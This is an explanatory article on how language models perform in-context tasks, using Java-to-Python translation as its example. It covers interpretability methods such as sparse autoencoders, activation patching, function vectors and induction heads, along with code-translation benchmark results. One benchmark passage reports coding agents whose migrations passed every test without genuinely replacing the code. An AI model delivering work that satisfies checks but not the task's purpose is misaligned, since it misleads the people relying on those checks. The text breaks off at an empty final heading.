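# How language models perform tasks set in the prompt: code translation and the features behind it

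## What are in-context abilities, and how are they studied from the inside?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task that appears only in its prompt, as an instruction, a few worked examples, or both. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. One such task is code translation, rewriting a program in another programming language so that it behaves the same. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two Llama-family models prompts with four short Java lines and their Python versions, followed by a fifth Java line with the Python side left blank.

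| Java | Python |
|---|---|
| `String message = "";` | `message = ""` |
| `public class MyClass {}` | `class MyClass:` |
| `public int value = 5;` | `value = 5` |
| `public void doSomething() {}` | `def do_something():` |
| `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` | |

The model receives this as plain text, with the name of the language before each piece of code, and the text ends after the last "Python:". A correct continuation is `for i in range(10):`. Each completed pair is a demonstration. The word "translate" does not appear in the prompt. A user could instead make the same request with a written instruction, "Translate this Java code into Python", followed by the loop and no demonstrations.

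Interest in this ability dates from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen language datasets using only instructions and demonstrations. GPT-3 sometimes matched or beat systems that had been trained further on thousands of examples of the task. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

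To produce `for i in range(10):`, a model has to identify the paired lines as translations rather than, say, errors and corrections. It also has to identify the output language as Python, which the label indicates and the syntax of the right-hand column confirms, and the Java line as a loop that counts from 0 to 9 and repeats something each time. Finally, it has to produce the Python form of this loop. None of the four demonstrations contains a loop, so that form has to come from training. The demonstrations do show smaller conventions, such as dropping declarations like `int` and changing `doSomething` to `do_something`.

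These are separate jobs in principle, and a model may well have separate mechanisms for them. With the written instruction, for example, the model doesn't need to infer the task, but it still has to work out what the Java loop does. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) similarly split translation between human languages into writing in the right language and preserving the meaning of the sentence, then looked for the parts of the model behind each. Code translation may not divide into the same two parts.

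### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in code, brackets and operators. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

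h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and MLP is the layer's feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can treat the final vector as a sum of contributions and examine what each component added.

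The attention part of a layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the running example, one head might retrieve the `10` from the Java loop while another uses the right-hand sides of the demonstrations. Information from the demonstrations can reach the position where the answer begins only through attention, which is why much research on in-context learning studies heads.

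The feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron multiplies the residual stream by its own input weights, sums the results, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. Many recent models, including the Llama family, add one more multiplication to this step.

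### Neurons, features and superposition

Many neurons respond to several different things, not just to a single concept such as "the output is Python" or "loop". Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for proper names, city names, date formats and tokens from programming languages.

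The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature, meaning whatever in the activations stands for one property of the input, as a direction in activation space. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network with more properties to represent than neurons can therefore give each property its own nearly perpendicular direction, and each neuron will then contribute to many features. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere, and one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs, because features that interfere are then rarely active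 together.

Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off by training a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. One would expect a model to store a property such as "this is Rust's range syntax" this way, since it is absent from almost all text.

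Whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large models is disputed. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis and point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, an image model that had supplied much of the early evidence, and attributed the hard-to-interpret neurons in its last layer to flaws in its architecture. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

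There is comparable evidence for language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" both times, which is what these seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they targeted raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

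*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, extended that last test to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same error. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if most neurons turn out to have one main job, finding the ones involved in writing the Java loop means checking a great many.

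### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the work on features avoids single neurons and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The input x is an activation, for instance the residual stream at one position in one layer, and b is a learned offset. The encoder W_enc gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves z, a list of feature strengths that are almost all zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results to get x̂, which should be close to x. Training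 adjusts the two matrices and the offset to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂ over a very large number of activations. Nobody specifies in advance which features the SAE should find.

A made-up case with two dimensions and three features shows the arithmetic. Let the feature directions be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Let the encoder score an activation by multiplying it with those same directions, and set b to zero and k to 1. For the activation x = (1.2, 1.6):

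- A scores 1.2.
- B scores 1.6.
- C scores 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0.

TopK keeps only C, so z = (0, 0, 2), and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the activation exactly. A and B had scores well above zero even though C alone accounts for the activation. Superposition causes this interference, and TopK has removed it.

The activation in the example also equals 1.2 × A + 1.6 × B exactly. If A stands for "Python", B for "loop" and C for "Python loop", the activation could come from one specific feature or from two general ones. The SAE uses the specific one because it is trained to use few features at a time. This is one reason different dictionaries can contain different features for the same ability.

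Instead of TopK, older SAEs use a function that sets negative scores to zero, along with a training penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty would also favour C, whose sum is 2.0, against 2.8 for A and B together. But it shrinks every strength towards zero, which TopK avoids. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions fell to the level they would expect from a model with a tenth of its training compute, so the dictionary had evidently missed a good deal that mattered. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises a further doubt about SAEs by arguing that ordinary neurons give just as sparse a basis.

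### Correlational and causal evidence

Suppose a feature is active every time a model is about to write Python in prompts like the one above, and inactive on ordinary prose. This correlational evidence shows that the feature's activity accompanies the task, but not which of the jobs the feature does or whether the model uses it. The feature might track the word "Java", curly brackets, or just a layout of paired lines.

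Labels add a further risk, because researchers choose them by reading the passages that activate an SAE feature. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" covers all of these cases and does well on a common automatic score, but it is much too broad. Researchers can partly guard against such errors by testing prompts with the same layout but a different relation, such as Java lines next to unrelated Python lines.

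Researchers get causal evidence by changing the model's activations and observing how the output changes. The simplest method is ablation, which switches off a head, a neuron or a feature by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many texts. If the translations get worse, the model needed that part for something in the prompt, but not necessarily for translation itself. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the prompt "The Colosseum is in", where the activations carry the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark and the fact that a location should follow. An ablation that damages any of these will spoil the answer. Similarly, ablating a head that reads the number 10 would ruin the Java loop even though that head isn't specific to translation. A lack of effect is also inconclusive, because backup heads sometimes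 compensate when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda mention one study in which this compensation offset about 70% of the loss.

In steering, the researcher gives the model only the Java line, with no instruction or demonstrations, adds a candidate vector for "translate into Python" to the residual stream, and checks whether the model outputs Python. Lasnier and colleagues use this set-up for human languages, adding their vectors at every token the model generates. Success shows that the vector is enough to produce the behaviour in that setting, but leaves open whether the model relies on the same vector when it has demonstrations. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests need not be the only form in which the model represents refusal.

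Activation patching is the most controlled of these methods, because it copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Take the original prompt and a second one in which all the demonstrations go from Java to Rust. The Python answer is `for i in range(10):` and the Rust answer begins `for i in 0..10`. Both start with `for i in`, so the researcher supplies those words in both runs and looks at the next token, where the Python prompt favours `range` and the Rust prompt favours `0`. The researcher saves the output of one head during the Python run, then runs the Rust prompt, overwrites the output of the same head with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. The size of the effect is

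Δ = log p(`range`, Rust prompt with the patch) − log p(`range`, Rust prompt)

If the patch raises the probability of `range` from 1% to 40%, Δ is the natural logarithm of 40, or about 3.7, and the head carries information about the target language. A head that only reads the loop bounds should score near zero, because the loop is the same in both prompts. Plain ablation lacks this control. Lasnier and colleagues automate the choice of position for whole sentences by feeding both runs the same correct partial answer and picking the token at which the two sets of predicted probabilities differ most.

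The results of patching depend on how the two prompts differ. To isolate the target language, Lasnier and colleagues replace the answers in the demonstrations with correct translations into other languages. To isolate meaning, they replace the answers with random sentences in the target language, so that only the correspondence between question and answer is lost. Both changes are easy to imitate in code. In a prompt that translates Java into Python, one can replace the answers with correct translations into a mixture of Rust, Go and PHP, or with Python lines that match none of the Java.

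The direction of copying also matters. Copying from the intact run into the altered one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If a Python answer requires both a head that signals "translate" and a head that signals "Python", and the altered prompt removes both signals, restoring only one head does not bring back the answer, so the restoring test misses both. Breaking either head, by copying its altered activity into the intact run, ruins the answer and so reveals that the head is needed. But if two heads back each other up, the breaking test misses them, because the remaining head still supplies the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a result in one direction does not imply the result in the other.

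Patching results are also specific to the prompts that produced them, so a head that matters for the loop may be irrelevant to a class definition. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a more general worry in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain-scanning study that seemed to find responses to social emotion in a dead fish. They report that probing (training a simple classifier on activations), sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. For a supposed Java-to-Python head, an obvious test is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model.

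## How well do language models translate code?

Researchers score translated code by compiling it, by running it on tests, or by measuring how closely it resembles a reference translation. A compiler catches errors such as undeclared variables and mismatched types, but it accepts many programs that compute the wrong thing. Take a Python line that divides an integer by 10 and a Java line that looks like its equivalent:

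| Python | Java |
|---|---|
| `i = i // 10` | `i = i / 10;` |

Translating Python's `i //= 10` into Java as `i /= 10` gives the wrong result for some negative integers. Both turn 27 into 2, but Python rounds down, so it turns −7 into −1, while Java rounds towards zero and gets 0. A correct Java version is `i = Math.floorDiv(i, 10);`. *Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 made this kind of mistake.

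Scores that measure how closely a translation resembles a reference are no better at catching incorrect translations. CodeBLEU, a common one, averages four comparisons with the reference: shared runs of tokens, shared keywords, similar syntax trees and similar data flow between variables. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested StructCoder, a small model built for translation. It got about 19% of its translations between Java and C# right, yet its CodeBLEU scores were close to those of a system that got 94% right across five languages.

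Most studies therefore report the share of translations that pass all their tests, which they call computational accuracy. Even this number depends on details such as how the code is extracted from the model's output. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) scored the same outputs of Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter code model, at 24% when they stripped only the formatting marks around the code, and at 56% when they also removed the model's explanations and repaired missing marks.

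Tests also cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. The division error above passes any test without negative numbers. A proof can cover all inputs, and Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) automated such proofs in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. They compile both programs to a lower-level language that the C and Rust compilers share. AI agents then write a proof that anything the Rust program can do, the C program can also do, and a proof checker verifies it. In one translation that failed, the C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer. Given a string of 2³² + 3 characters, it gets a length of 3 and copies three characters. The Rust version goes through the whole string and crashes. Two existing validation tools had missed this difference.

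### Two earlier studies

Pan and colleagues had seven models translate 1,700 samples of C, C++, Go, Java and Python from three benchmarks and two real projects. Average success ranged from 2.1% for a version of Vicuna to 47.3% for GPT-4. These averages give the two real projects as much weight as the benchmarks. GPT-4 correctly translated 82% of the short programs from CodeNet, a collection of contest solutions. It also translated 22 files from Apache Commons CLI, a Java library, and three of the translations compiled. None of its translations of Click, a Python library, worked.

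The researchers then sorted 1,748 bugs in GPT-4's failed translations into 15 categories. The largest category, at 24.3%, was breaking a rule of the target language, such as leaving an unused import in Go. Misreading the program's input made up 18.1%, wrong data types 11.5% and missing imports 8.6%. Wrong operators, as in the division example, made up only 0.6%.

Tao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation*, covered more languages. They wrote solutions to 164 problems in 14 languages, with equivalent tests for each, and ran over 110,000 translations with open code models. For CodeLlama-13B, 86.2% of translations into Python passed the tests, compared with 66.9% of translations from Python. Translating from Python into Go first, and then into the target language, improved the results.

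### Single translations in 2026

Strong models now translate most short programs correctly. Fan and colleagues scored the first output of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on G-TransEval, a benchmark of single methods in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. On average, 92.9% of its translations passed across all 20 translation directions. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo scored 93.2%, so this benchmark probably can't distinguish between today's models. Whole classes were much harder to translate. The models' translations often compiled but failed their tests, because the methods in a class depend on one another.

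In *TRACE*, Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,000 tasks translating code between C++, Java and Python. Claude 4 with extended reasoning did best, with 95.5% correct, although the researchers had removed every task that no model could solve. Across the models, 23.5% of the correct translations took more than twice as long as the best version or used far more memory. CodeLlama-34B's Python version of a greatest-common-divisor algorithm passed the ordinary tests but ran over 500 times slower than GPT-4o-mini's on large numbers.

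In the most recent result on a frontier model, Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs, 13 lines long on average, into Rust. They proved 486 of the translations correct and found three that were wrong, two of them only when the computer runs out of memory. Their system couldn't handle seven others. The remaining 23 differed from the C programs only on inputs for which C leaves the behaviour undefined. GPT-6 Sol worked through Codex CLI, a coding agent, and may have tested its drafts, so the translations may not have been single attempts.

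Small open models are much weaker. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested eight older ones on translating code from Go, Java and Python into each other and into C# and Rust. Codestral got 56.3% of the translations right, and no other model exceeded 28%. When the researchers showed Codestral the error message or the failed test and let it try once more, its total rose to 70.3%.

### Agents and whole repositories

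A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results, often for hours. In *ReCodeAgent*, Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues (2026) divided the work among four agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One studies the project, one plans the translation, one writes it, and one runs the tests and reports failures back to the writer. They translated 118 projects with an average of 1,975 lines each. The original developers' tests, which the agents could not see in their checked translations, gave these results:

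| Direction | Projects | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Rust | 6 | 229 of 229 |
| Python to JavaScript | 8 | 74 of 74 |
| Java to Python | 4 | 1,078 of 1,181 |
| C to Rust | 100 | 441 of 623 |

The overall pass rate was 86.5%, against 25.7% for four earlier tools running on the same model. Removing the agent that runs the tests lowered the pass rate by 30.3 percentage points. Scores like these measure the whole process of drafting, testing and repair, so we can learn little from them about what the model computes when it first writes a line.

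Results are much less favourable on a stricter benchmark, *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which set agents 20 large migrations of real software. Seven of the migrations replaced the programming language, each with 4,400 to 39,800 lines of source code. A run scores zero unless it really replaces the old code and passes every fixed test. A run that does both gets 40 points, plus 10 for each of six other agents that fails to find a difference in behaviour within an hour.

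Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made 182 attempts at the language migrations and averaged 5.6 points out of 100. The agent actually replaced the old code in 100 of these attempts. Twelve of those translations also passed every fixed test, and only four passed the checks of all six checking agents. In one failure, the original Go library accepted a comma as the decimal separator in a timestamp, while the Zig translation treated the same text as an ordinary string.

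This is compatible with the high test pass rates in *ReCodeAgent*, since Hong and colleagues give no credit for a nearly correct repository. Across all four kinds of migration in their benchmark, 58% of the runs that replaced the old code passed at least 99% of the tests, but only 26% passed them all. Nine language-migration runs passed every test without a genuine migration, so they would have counted as successes if scored by tests alone. In five of these, the agents rewrote a C library in Rust statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, which defeats the purpose of moving to Rust.

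### Where the errors fall

Direction matters a great deal, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rates on G-TransEval show:

| From | To | Pass rate | Pass rate in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | Python | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| C# | JavaScript | 96.5% | 75.4% |
| Java | Python | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| C++ | Java | 99.8% | 92.7% |

Fan and colleagues attribute the gaps to types. C++ requires programmers to declare each variable's type and Python doesn't, so a model translating Python to C++ has to infer the types. This can't be the whole explanation, because Java also requires type declarations and is still harder to translate into C++ than C++ is into Java. The gaps also depend on the programs being translated. The gap between C++ and Python was 23 points on the first benchmark but about 7 on a second, which had fewer type annotations and more complex logic.

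Tao and colleagues tested all 182 directions between their 14 languages, which helps separate the difficulty of reading a language from that of writing it. Depending on the source language, CodeLlama-13B passed 54 to 73% of the time when writing Rust and 81 to 91% when writing Python. Since these ranges don't overlap, much of the difficulty seems to lie in writing the target language. This pattern fits a model that reads every language into a common form and then writes from it, but it also fits one that relies on stored correspondences and has learned fewer of them for Rust. Some pairs stand out, such as JavaScript and TypeScript, which reached 98.8% in both directions, presumably because TypeScript extends JavaScript and most lines can stay the same.

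The types of error also vary with the language pair. In Pan and colleagues' study, breaking the target language's rules made up 78% of the bugs from C to Go, while misread input made up 60% from Go to Python. Part of this difference comes from the languages themselves, because some mistakes that a Go compiler would reject don't surface in Python until the code runs. Of Codestral's translations into Go, 34% failed to compile. Almost all of its Python translations compiled, but 32% crashed when run.

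Other constructs are hard to translate because their meaning depends on code elsewhere. Java allows several methods with the same name and different inputs, whereas in a Python class a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name. When GPT-4 translated Commons CLI, it sometimes kept the shared name, so only the last method remained, even though each method could look correct in isolation.

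Longer programs contain more such dependencies, so the effect of length itself is hard to isolate. Length also lowers the success rate simply because more units have to be correct. The projects in *ReCodeAgent* average 43 functions or similar units. If a model translated each unit correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would get all 43 right with probability 0.99⁴³, or about 65%. A lower success rate on large projects therefore doesn't show that the model uses a different or worse method on them.

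### Translating through another language

In the Go experiment, Tao and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B translate each Python program into Go first, and then from Go into the target language if the Go version passed its tests. The average pass rate from Python into the 13 other languages rose from 66.9% to 71.3%. Translating through Go benefited from test results, which direct translation lacked. It also gave the model easier text to start from, since Go uses plain loops and conditions where Python programmers often write compact expressions. The higher pass rate therefore doesn't show that the model represents programs internally in something like Go.

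A comparison in the same study supports this simpler reading. The researchers also had the model rewrite the Python in a plain procedural style before translating it, with no intermediate language. That alone produced more than half of the gain, raising the average to 69.7%. With CodeLlama-34B, rewriting the Python and translating through Go each added 3.0 points. Translating through TypeScript, Dart or Swift made the 13B model's results slightly worse.

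English was a poor intermediate language in Kowalczuk and colleagues' tests. They had Dolphin-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, describe each program in English and then write the translation from the description alone. Its success rate fell from 22.7% to 12.7%, mostly because more programs ran but gave wrong answers. The descriptions evidently left out details of the code. An internal representation need not lose the same details, so neither experiment shows whether a model's activations pass through an intermediate language when it translates directly.

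### Why a correct translation leaves the mechanism open

A model could correctly translate `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` into `for i in range(10):` in either of two ways. It may work out that the loop counts from 0 to 9 and then express this in Python, using machinery that it also uses for other loops and other languages. Or it may have stored a correspondence between these two patterns during training, with a slot for the 10, alongside many thousands of others for different constructs and language pairs.

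A less common loop makes a better test. To translate `for (int i = 3; i <= 20; i += 4)`, the model has to produce `range(3, 21, 4)`, raising the limit from 20 to 21 because Python's range excludes its upper limit. Renaming the variables is another test, since names shouldn't matter to a general procedure. But a more flexible template could handle these changes too, and a large enough collection of templates can match a general procedure on any finite set of tests.

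The two are even harder to tell apart on the benchmarks because many of the problems come from public websites, so the models may have seen solutions in several languages. Kowalczuk and colleagues wrote 14 new tasks to reduce this risk. Codestral got 55% of them right, which is between its scores on the two public datasets, but 14 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

Swift provides better evidence against simple memorisation of pairs. According to Tao and colleagues, StarCoderBase's training data contained no Swift code, so the model could hardly have memorised Swift-Python pairs. It still translated Swift into Python correctly 80% of the time, but Python into Swift only 34% of the time. However, each prompt included two worked examples, and Swift shares much of its syntax with languages the model did know, so it could have reused correspondences from those.

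## How does a model represent the task it has inferred?

A model first has to work out from the prompt that the answer should be a Python translation, whether it then translates with a general procedure or from stored correspondences. Researchers have studied at which layers this information reaches the end of the prompt and what form it takes there. Nearly all of these studies use tasks much simpler than code translation, often with one-word answers.

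### The layers that need the prompt

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, hid the prompt from a model partway through its layers. In the early layers, attention heads could carry information from the instructions and demonstrations to later tokens as usual. From a chosen layer onward, the researchers blocked this by adding −∞ to the attention scores of the instruction and demonstration positions, which made the resulting attention weights exactly zero. If the model still performs the task, the residual streams of the remaining tokens must already contain what it needed from the prompt.

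The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, five demonstrations of translation between English and French. Each demonstration used the labels "Q:" and "A:", which didn't reveal the task. When the masking began in the early layers, the translations scored close to zero. When it began a few layers later, around the middle of the model, the score was almost back to normal, and starting it even later made little difference. The score levelled off at around layer 16 for translation into French and around layer 13 for translation into English.

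Other models reached the plateau at different depths, BLOOM 3B at layers 15 to 20 of 30 and GPT-Neo 2.7B at about layer 25 of 32. Neither size nor architecture explained the differences. In both models, adding demonstrations hardly changed the layer where the plateau began.

Sia and colleagues also hid the sentence that the model had to translate. Performance then recovered much later and more slowly, often only a few layers before the end. So a model may have identified the task by mid-depth while it is still using the content. If code translation works the same way, Llama would no longer need the four Java-Python pairs halfway through its layers, but it would need the fifth Java line until much later.

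Sia and colleagues tested writing Python programs from English descriptions, but not translating code from one programming language to another. StarCoder2 7B, a model trained mainly on code, showed the same sharp change at layers 20 to 23, and the 3B version showed it at layer 19. Llama 2 7B was weak at the task, and its performance rose only gradually as the masking started later. Perhaps a model has a clear switching point only for tasks it does well. StarCoder2 also did well when the instruction was visible and only the demonstrations were hidden, because it has a strong tendency to write Python. A less expected target language, such as Rust, would therefore better test what the demonstrations contribute.

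### Function vectors

The masking experiments show by which layer the task information has arrived, but not how the model represents it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few attention heads write much of this information as a single vector at the last token of the prompt. They call this a function vector and build it in four steps.

First, they collect prompts that demonstrate a task t, such as giving the opposite of a word, and keep those that the model answers correctly. For each head, they average the output at the last token over these prompts:

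ā(t) = (1/N) × [a(p₁) + a(p₂) + … + a(p_N)]

Here a(p) is the head's output on prompt p, and N is the number of prompts. The prompts contain different words, so averaging removes most of what is specific to any one word and keeps what the prompts share.

Second, they shuffle the answers within each prompt, as in "hot → down, up → night, day → cold, dark →". The words and layout stay the same but the relation is gone. They run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from the good prompts, and measure how much more likely the right answer y becomes:

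effect = P(y | shuffled prompt, a replaced by ā(t)) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

This is activation patching in the restoring direction, except that the inserted activation is an average over many runs.

Third, they average the effect of each head over all prompts and all tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they keep 10 of 448 heads. They use the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks.

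Fourth, they sum those outputs and add the result to the residual stream h at the last token of a prompt with no demonstrations, about a third of the way through the layers:

v(t) = sum of ā(t) over the selected heads

h′ = h + v(t)

An invented example with three heads and two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose head A outputs (2, 0) and (4, 2) on two good prompts, so its average is (3, 1). On the shuffled prompt above, the model gives the right answer, "light", a probability of 10%.

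| Head | Average output | Probability of "light" after the replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 34% | 0.24 |
| B | (1, 2) | 26% | 0.16 |
| C | (4, −2) | 11% | 0.01 |

Head C has the largest output but almost no effect, so it is left out of the sum. The function vector is (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3). If the residual stream for the bare prompt "big →" is (1, −2) at the chosen layer, adding the vector changes it to (5, 1). The vector works if the model now answers "small".

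On six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French word translation, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so these figures measure how much of its existing ability the vector recovers. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead of the selected heads' outputs raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%.

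The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given `The word "daily" means`, GPT-J normally continued with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours". The vector sometimes made it translate the rest of the sentence too, although the demonstrations contained only single words. So the vector represented something broader than "translate this word".

Function vectors don't contain the answer or a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues read them with the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final output. The top words for the capitals vector included "Moscow" and "Bangkok", but those for the English-to-French vector were nonsense. They then built artificial vectors with the same top 100 words as the originals. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the artificial one. Function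 vectors also stopped working when added in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task. A function vector for Java-to-Python translation would presumably start the translation without containing any of the loop.

Some of these vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. In GPT-J, the resulting vector produced the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ordinary prompting with ten demonstrations. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, where it was correct 6% of the time, compared with 45% for prompting. "Translate" and "into Python" might be separable in the same way, but there is little reason to assume so from these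 mixed results.

### Task vectors

In the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reported a similar finding with a simpler method. They add an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and an arrow after the demonstrations, and save the residual stream at that arrow in one middle layer. They then give the model only the real input and an arrow, and overwrite the residual stream at the new arrow with the saved one. The unrelated word ensures the saved vector can't depend on the real input.

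Across 18 tasks and several models with up to 30 billion parameters, using the vector kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. Without the vector or any demonstrations, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues also tested whether a model follows the vector or the demonstrations when they conflict. They gave LLaMA demonstrations that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and inserted a task vector for the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers still had access to the demonstrations but evidently made little use of them, which fits the masking results.

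A task vector is the entire residual stream at one position, including anything the model stores there that is unrelated to the task. Some later work splits it into sparse features for that reason. A function vector contains only the average output of attention heads with a measured effect, and it is added to the residual stream, whereas a task vector replaces it. Success with a function vector is therefore more specific evidence about which parts of the model carry the task. Both kinds of vector come from demonstrations, and a written instruction may well produce a different vector.

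Hendel and colleagues list two limits of their work that matter for code. All their tasks had single-token answers, and they didn't explain how a model forms the vector or how later layers use it.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

An older explanation of in-context learning relies on a different kind of head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by how it continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to write B. The paper argues that these heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying.

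Literal copying would not be enough in the running example. If we treat "Python:" as a single token, an induction head could copy only what followed it earlier, which was `message`, `class`, `value` or `def`, but the right answer begins with `for`.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they fed each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head, at each token in the second copy, attended to the token that had followed it in the first. To find function-vector heads, they used Todd and colleagues' measure. The top 2% of heads on each measure had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five.

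The scores are nevertheless correlated. A typical function-vector head scores higher for induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, which makes simple ablations misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt switched off the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks with ten demonstrations fell, as earlier studies had found. But when they spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell by about the same amount as when they switched off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

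The disagreement with the 2022 work arises partly because the studies measured different things. The 2022 work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. A model can evidently use earlier text to predict later text without using it to infer a task.

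Many function-vector heads also seem to begin as induction heads. In the Pythia models, which have saved copies from different stages of training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had scored high for induction early on and then changed, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed the other way. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex one, but they didn't test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

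### How single demonstrations contribute

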